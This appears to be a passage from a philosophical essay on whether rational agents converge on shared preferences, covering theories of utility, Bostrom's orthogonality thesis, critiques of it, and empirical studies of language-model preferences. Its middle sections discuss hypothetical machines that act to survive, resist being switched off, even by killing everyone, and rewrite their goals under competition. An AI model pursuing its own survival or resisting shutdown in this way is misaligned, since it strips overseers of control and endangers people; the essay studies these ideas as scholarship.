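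Behaviourism also rules out indecision. Sugden's Jane could not say whether she preferred £10 to a small chance of £15,000. A behaviourist would say she revealed a preference as soon as she chose either option, even if she chose it only because the shop was about to close. Sugden mentions a related problem about indifference, which Samuelson avoided by taking as an axiom that people strictly prefer whatever they choose. Sugden thinks this works only because Samuelson was writing about consumers facing market prices.

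### Utility as a state of mind

Mentalists take preferences to be states of mind that help cause choices. Hausman holds that a preference is a "total comparative evaluation", a judgement that one thing is better than another, taking into account everything the person considers relevant. If Bonnie would enjoy an evening out but stays at home because she promised to babysit, in everyday speech we would say she preferred to go out. Economists say she preferred to stay at home, because they count her promise as part of what determines her preference.

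The main argument for mentalism is that preferences explain things that a list of choices doesn't. When Donald Trump was elected in 2016, the share prices of companies that run private prisons rose sharply, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing such prisons. Economists can explain this if investors wanted higher returns and thought the election had made them more likely, but nobody chooses "higher returns" from a menu. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List make a more general argument by comparing preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see but believe in because their best theories need them. Choices may be most of our evidence for preferences, but it doesn't follow that preferences are just choices.

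The experiments on reversals and arbitrary numbers are harder for mentalists to deal with. On Hausman's account, a preference determines choices, together with beliefs and constraints, and reflects what the person considers relevant. In Ariely's experiment, students' social security numbers influenced how much they offered for a keyboard, though presumably none of them thought the numbers relevant to its value. If preferences include everything besides beliefs and constraints that influences choices, then a student's preference for the keyboard partly reflected their social security number. But if preferences include only what people consider relevant, then something other than preference partly determined what the students did.

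Hausman could reply that his account is an idealisation, since he accepts that people only roughly satisfy the axioms. This seems reasonable. A theory of preference can allow for influences that people would disown, just as a theory of gravity isn't refuted when the wind blows a leaf about. But then a mentalist can't infer someone's utility function from their behaviour without deciding which influences to ignore.

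Whether rational agents must share preferences is a much easier question to understand if mentalists are right. If Ruth's preference is an evaluation that she makes for reasons, we can ask whether those reasons are good. Hausman thinks we often should ask this, even when she has made no factual mistake. New experience may lead her to consider relevant what she used to ignore. Indifference to future Tuesdays also seems irrational to him, even if it is consistent with a person's other preferences.

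Hausman accepts that the theory of rational choice specifies no aims that everyone must have. A mentalist can say that Owen has bad reasons for not minding the rain, but still has to find something wrong with those reasons.

### Utility as an interpretation

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each proposed that people have whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of them, a view called interpretivism. We work out someone's beliefs and desires together, as we might translate an unfamiliar language, by looking for an interpretation on which what they say and do is mostly reasonable. On this view, a preference need not be either a pattern of choices or a separate state inside the head. If someone has a utility function, it is part of the best interpretation of them, and their brain need not store any numbers.

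Interpretivism copes well with people who are only roughly consistent. A behaviourist finds two conflicting patterns in the answers of the student who chose a near-certain 400 points but put a higher price on the chance of 1,600. A mentalist has to ask which answer came from his real preference. An interpretivist can say that he likes bets he will probably win and isn't very good at turning probabilities into prices. That makes sense of both answers, and of another student's comment that a bet seemed different when there was nothing to compare it with.

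However, several interpretations may make equally good sense of someone. Owen's bets on the weather fitted a credence of 0.25 in rain and a greater need for money on wet days, but they fitted a credence of 0.5 and no such need just as well. Interpretivists usually answer that we should also consider what he says and attribute to him the attitudes that would be most reasonable for someone in his position. But then the interpreter needs a view about what is reasonable to want. Two interpreters with different views might assign Owen different utility functions on the same evidence, and it isn't obvious that either would be mistaken.

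Interpretivism also gives the shared-preference thesis some support. Davidson thought we can understand people only if we find that they agree with us about a great deal, including much of what is worth wanting. If someone seemed to want nothing that we could see any point in, we would have more reason to think we had misunderstood them than that their values were completely alien. So there may be a limit to how much people's preferences can differ if they can understand each other.

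This limit is loose, though. We can understand both Ruth and Owen even though they differ about wet clothes, because we know what both attitudes are like. Davidson's argument also concerns what we need to interpret someone, and Hubin would say, as he did about the person who wanted a saucer of mud, that a desire isn't irrational just because we don't understand it.

### When there is no prior function

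The standard reply is that people should take their utility function as given. This works when Ruth chooses between tea and coffee, but it doesn't help much when she has no preference until someone asks for one. Suppose Ruth and Owen would each pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and neither has a more definite preference. They have tasted the same wine and know the same facts about it. A shopkeeper asks Ruth whether she would pay $25 and Owen whether he would pay $8, and both say yes. If Ariely and colleagues are right, Ruth may go on to pay around $27 for such bottles while Owen refuses to pay more than $12, and both may be consistent from then on.

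Decision theory requires each of them to act on the preference they now have, but it doesn't settle which preference to form, because any price in the range would have given them a consistent ordering. Someone who wants to advise Ruth before she answers needs other standards. Some of these are procedural, such as ignoring numbers that have nothing to do with the wine, or thinking about what else she could buy for $25. Following these standards would remove the shopkeeper's influence, but might leave her with the same range.

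A defender of the shared-preference thesis might argue that where people have no settled preference, good reasons could give them one without overturning anything they already want. But the experiments give little sign that reasons would lead everyone to the same preference, and nothing about the wine favours a valuation of $27 over one of $12. Almost all the students in Ariely's experiment did agree that the highly rated wine was worth more than the other one. They had been told something that counted in favour of that wine, although some may only have been thinking that it would cost more in a shop.

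## Whether greater intelligence would bring goals together, from 2010

When people agree about what to want, it is hard to tell whether the cause is reason or their common human nature. Intelligent machines might help separate the two, because they need not resemble human beings. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that the dispute between Hume and Kant might therefore matter a great deal in practice. If Hume was right, a machine could value anything at all, however intelligent and rational it was. If Kant was right, some values are more rational than others, and a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject irrational values inherited from its predecessors. Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so machines that became much more intelligent might become morally better too.

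Chalmers saw gaps in the Kantian prediction. A machine could be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, which may already have morality built into it. A machine's values could also depend on its intelligence without improving as its intelligence grew. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, but he noticed that people who discuss artificial intelligence tend to assume a design in which goals are separate from reasoning. Such designs are certainly possible, at least for limited systems, but he did not think it obvious that all intelligent machines would have one, or that humans do.

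### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the Humean view of machines its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a very intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

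The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A machine may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. A machine that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A program could predict the outcomes of each available act and choose the act with the highest expected utility. If a programmer reversed the sign of every utility, the program would pursue what it used to avoid, and its predictions would be as good as before. The argument is convincing for machines whose goals occupy a separate part of the program, but it applies less well to machines that acquire their knowledge and goals through the same training.

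Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

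Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. So the orthogonality thesis contradicts the shared-preference thesis only if rationality requires nothing more than skill at planning. If it requires more, someone who thinks that all fully rational agents want the same things can say that the paperclip machine is intelligent but not fully rational.

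The thesis also concerns which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a machine a particular goal. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from this modest claim to a much stronger one about how likely hostile machines are. The criticism is fair, since a combination can be possible and almost never occur. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog gives a separate reason to expect varied goals, which is that superintelligence could emerge from programs written to fight wars, exploit stock markets or comfort lonely people. It adds that even if Kant was right about rational agents, a machine might be extremely effective without being that kind of agent.

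Bostrom does expect intelligent machines to agree about some means, because a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives and keeps that goal. He calls this instrumental convergence. It would not make machines want the same outcomes, because each would want its own survival. Like the two copies of Skalse's program, they could have matching self-locating preferences and still fight.

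### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for means-end intelligence but object to its common use in arguing that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct that argument as follows.

1. Superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect, and people could not control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
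3. So superintelligent machines threaten humanity's survival.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first it means the broad abilities that human beings have, at a much higher level, while in the second it means only skill at achieving given goals. But human beings can also step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that it would be better to lose. They see no reason why a machine that exceeds us in virtually every respect couldn't do the same.

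Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player. Defenders of the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity expect the player to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to expect the first two realisations but not the third.

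Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better than breaking it, other things being equal, and the machine will see this.

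Häggström also imagines a paperclip machine considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal. If it switched because ecosystems seemed more valuable, Häggström says, then making paperclips was never its final goal.

This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but only for machines with one definite final goal by which they judge everything else. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. Human beings often revise their goals, and he suggests that this is because we don't know clearly what our final goals are. Intelligent machines might be equally unclear about theirs. Müller and Cannon would then be right that the machines could revise their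 goals, but the machines would not necessarily all arrive at the same ones. Smith's two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, reflected as carefully as anyone could and still disagreed.

### What moral realism would have to add

Reflection would be more likely to produce agreement if there were moral facts for machines to discover. Häggström thinks that three things would have to be true before such facts could be relied on to change a machine's goals:

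1. There is an objectively true morality (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each an even chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all three at 1 in 8. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule the combination out.

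The third claim is the hardest to defend for machines. Suppose the true morality forbids whatever causes more suffering than pleasure. The Go player could know that killing everyone would do this and still care only about Go. A defender could say that anyone who really understands that an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. Bostrom answers that a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability this understanding requires. The defender would then have to show that nothing can be superb at planning without that ability.

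Agreement may also be a matter of degree. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of a machine's goal as a point that may move as the machine reflects, and ask where it could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it could settle in only one place. There could also be a moderate number of possible places, in which case the machine's starting goal would determine which one it reached.

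### Competition and a common utility function

Machines might also come to have similar goals even if there are no moral facts. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a machine may have good reason to change its own utility function if other agents can see the change and will treat the machine better as a result.

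Suppose a paperclip machine working alone would make 1,000 paperclips. A thumbtack machine would work with it, but expects to be betrayed. If both machines visibly rewrite themselves to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, they can trust each other, and together they will make 1,500 of each. The paperclip machine therefore gets more paperclips by coming to value thumbtacks as well. A more intelligent machine would be better at noticing such opportunities, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

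Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of Bostrom's thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version holds only that this is possible in some environment. Their examples count against the strong version but not the weak one, because a machine powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to change its goals.

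They then imagine extreme competition, which has four features:

1. Many machines compete for resources that they need to survive.
2. A machine that does slightly worse than its neighbours dies.
3. All the machines have the same technology.
4. They do not agree to limit the competition.

Let p be the share of a machine's utility function that is devoted to influencing others, for example by making the machine a loyal ally. If most machines have p = 0.50, one with p = 0.51 is a slightly more attractive ally and gets more resources. The others must match it or die, and then another machine moves to 0.52. In the end, p is close to 1 for every survivor, and almost nothing is left of their original goals.

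This would be a kind of agreement, but one caused by strategic pressure. Before the competition began, the machines could have perceived the world in exactly the same way and still had different goals. They change because others reward the change and those that refuse disappear, not because they learn that loyalty is more valuable than paperclips. Similarly, if a law makes every shopkeeper close on Sundays, the closures don't show that they all saw a reason to rest. And if the desire the survivors share is for their own survival, they still want incompatible things.

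Even extreme competition might not produce a single utility function. Miller and colleagues imagine that machines can be Aggressive or Passive. Suppose pairs of machines meet to divide 10 units. Two Passive machines get 5 each, an Aggressive one takes all 10 from a Passive one, and two Aggressive ones fight and lose 5 each. If a is the proportion of Aggressive machines, the average results are

Aggressive: −5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 15a

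Passive: 0a + 5(1 − a) = 5 − 5a.

These are equal when a is 1/2. If more than half the machines are Aggressive, Passive machines do better, and if fewer than half are, Aggressive machines do better. So the population settles at half Aggressive and half Passive, even though all the machines face the same pressure and know the same facts.

### How alike language models' preferences are

These arguments were about imaginary machines. Researchers have since begun to measure the preferences of large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 of these models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders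 to reduce the effect of position.

They assumed that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), which varies from one occasion to the next with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. If x is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers found the averages and variances that best fitted each model's choices. These fits were more accurate for larger models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle.

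Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, a pattern they call utility convergence. They compared the utilities of every pair of models using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when one model's list of utilities is a positive multiple of the other's. They also compared each model with the four closest to it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found smaller differences in utilities among the more capable models.

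Two models can have highly similar utilities and still rank some outcomes differently. If one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, −0.4 and −0.6, and another gives them 1, −0.6 and −0.4, their similarity is 0.97, but they rank the last two outcomes in opposite orders. Some of the outcomes are also self-locating. "You receive a pet parrot" refers to whichever model reads it, so two models that both like this outcome may agree only that each should have a parrot.

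Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from 10 companies and had each model begin the task it chose. In one experiment the models chose between two questions to answer, and in another between two pieces of professional work to start. The researchers also gave the models free time to write or to use a computer.

| What the models did | How alike they were |
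|---|---|
| Chose questions to answer | Median rank correlation of about 0.79 |
| Chose professional tasks | Rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, with some pairs near zero or slightly negative |
| Wrote essays on any subject | 84% of 400 essays had the same "contemplative" tone |
| Used a computer freely | Different models did different things |

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The experiment on questions compared ten types, so two models would score 0.79 if their rankings matched except for two swaps, one between types four places apart and one between adjacent types. That is a good deal of agreement, but the models agreed less about work. When they had a computer and nothing to do, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns.

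### Whether the measurements describe stable preferences

Language models' preferences, like people's, can depend on how a researcher asks about them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, sometimes with no context and sometimes as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. When models compared countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the small Llama 8B the least, so a more capable model does not necessarily have steadier preferences.

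These results weaken claims about exact trade-offs more than claims that models are broadly alike. All five models favoured poorer countries more in a video script and richer ones more when there was no context, so models can be alike in how their answers vary with the task. But on subjective questions, some models favoured richer countries overall and others favoured poorer ones.

The wording of a question can also hide agreement. An earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than its other models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) traces much of the difference to the prompt, which asked for advice and offered the answers in a fixed order. With a better prompt, all four models gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by diverting a trolley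 towards one. But all four came from the same company, so their agreement is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence.

Researchers also disagree about how well a utility function fits models' preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues on seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. But Wang and colleagues report that offering models their preferred outcomes as rewards did not reliably improve their work. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function fitted six models' numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. However, the models were judging what a user would want, so the results may reflect their skill with numbers more than their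 own preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman's result is a bigger problem for mentalists, who take preferences to be states that help cause behaviour. If a model's answers favour one outcome over another, but it works no harder to bring that outcome about, it may only have a consistent way of answering questions. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their models had to act on their choices.

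### Shared training as an explanation

Models might resemble each other because of their intelligence, or because of the way companies make them. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that the main cause is training on overlapping text. Companies also tune their models in similar ways, using human ratings to make them helpful and harmless. According to Wang and colleagues, Jiang and others argued in 2025 that this kind of tuning penalises diversity and rewards consensus.

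The existing studies can't properly separate these explanations, because more capable models have usually had more training as well. None of the researchers compared equally capable models trained on very different texts. Wang and colleagues also had no access to models before tuning, so they could not tell which preferences came from the training text and which from the tuning.

They argue that some preferences are hard to explain by what companies reward. Companies want models to do tedious work, for example, but the models tended to avoid it, and the more capable ones avoided it more. This gives some reason to doubt that tuning deliberately produced every shared preference, but little reason to doubt that training produced them, since the text that models learn from contains many complaints about tedious work.

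Two other findings favour the training explanation. In the experiment on professional tasks, weaker models tended to agree with each other, and so did stronger models. If intelligence alone drew models towards the right preferences, there would be no obvious reason for the weaker ones to agree on different preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups were trained differently, though they allow that some preferences may emerge with capability. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's political preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new cases. If this did not make the model less capable, its capability had not determined its preferences.

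Some of the models' preferences also make it unlikely that models are discovering what is really worth wanting. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues' results cast doubt on the exact figure, but even a much smaller difference would be hard to defend.

A defender of the shared-preference thesis has one good reply, which is that training text is the closest thing a language model has to perception. If models that learn from the same text end up with similar preferences, that might seem to be what the thesis predicts. Models also learn chemistry from the same textbooks, and nobody thinks that makes them wrong about it.

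But the text contains people's preferences as well as facts. A model can learn from it that tedious work is repetitive and that people dislike such work, and may simply imitate the dislike. To find out whether the facts alone are enough to produce such preferences, someone would have to train capable models on text that described the world but left out what anyone wanted or valued. Such text would be very hard to produce, because a truthful description of the world includes what people want. A more practical test would be to give two models the same facts with opposite evaluations, and see whether their preferences grew more alike as they became more capable.
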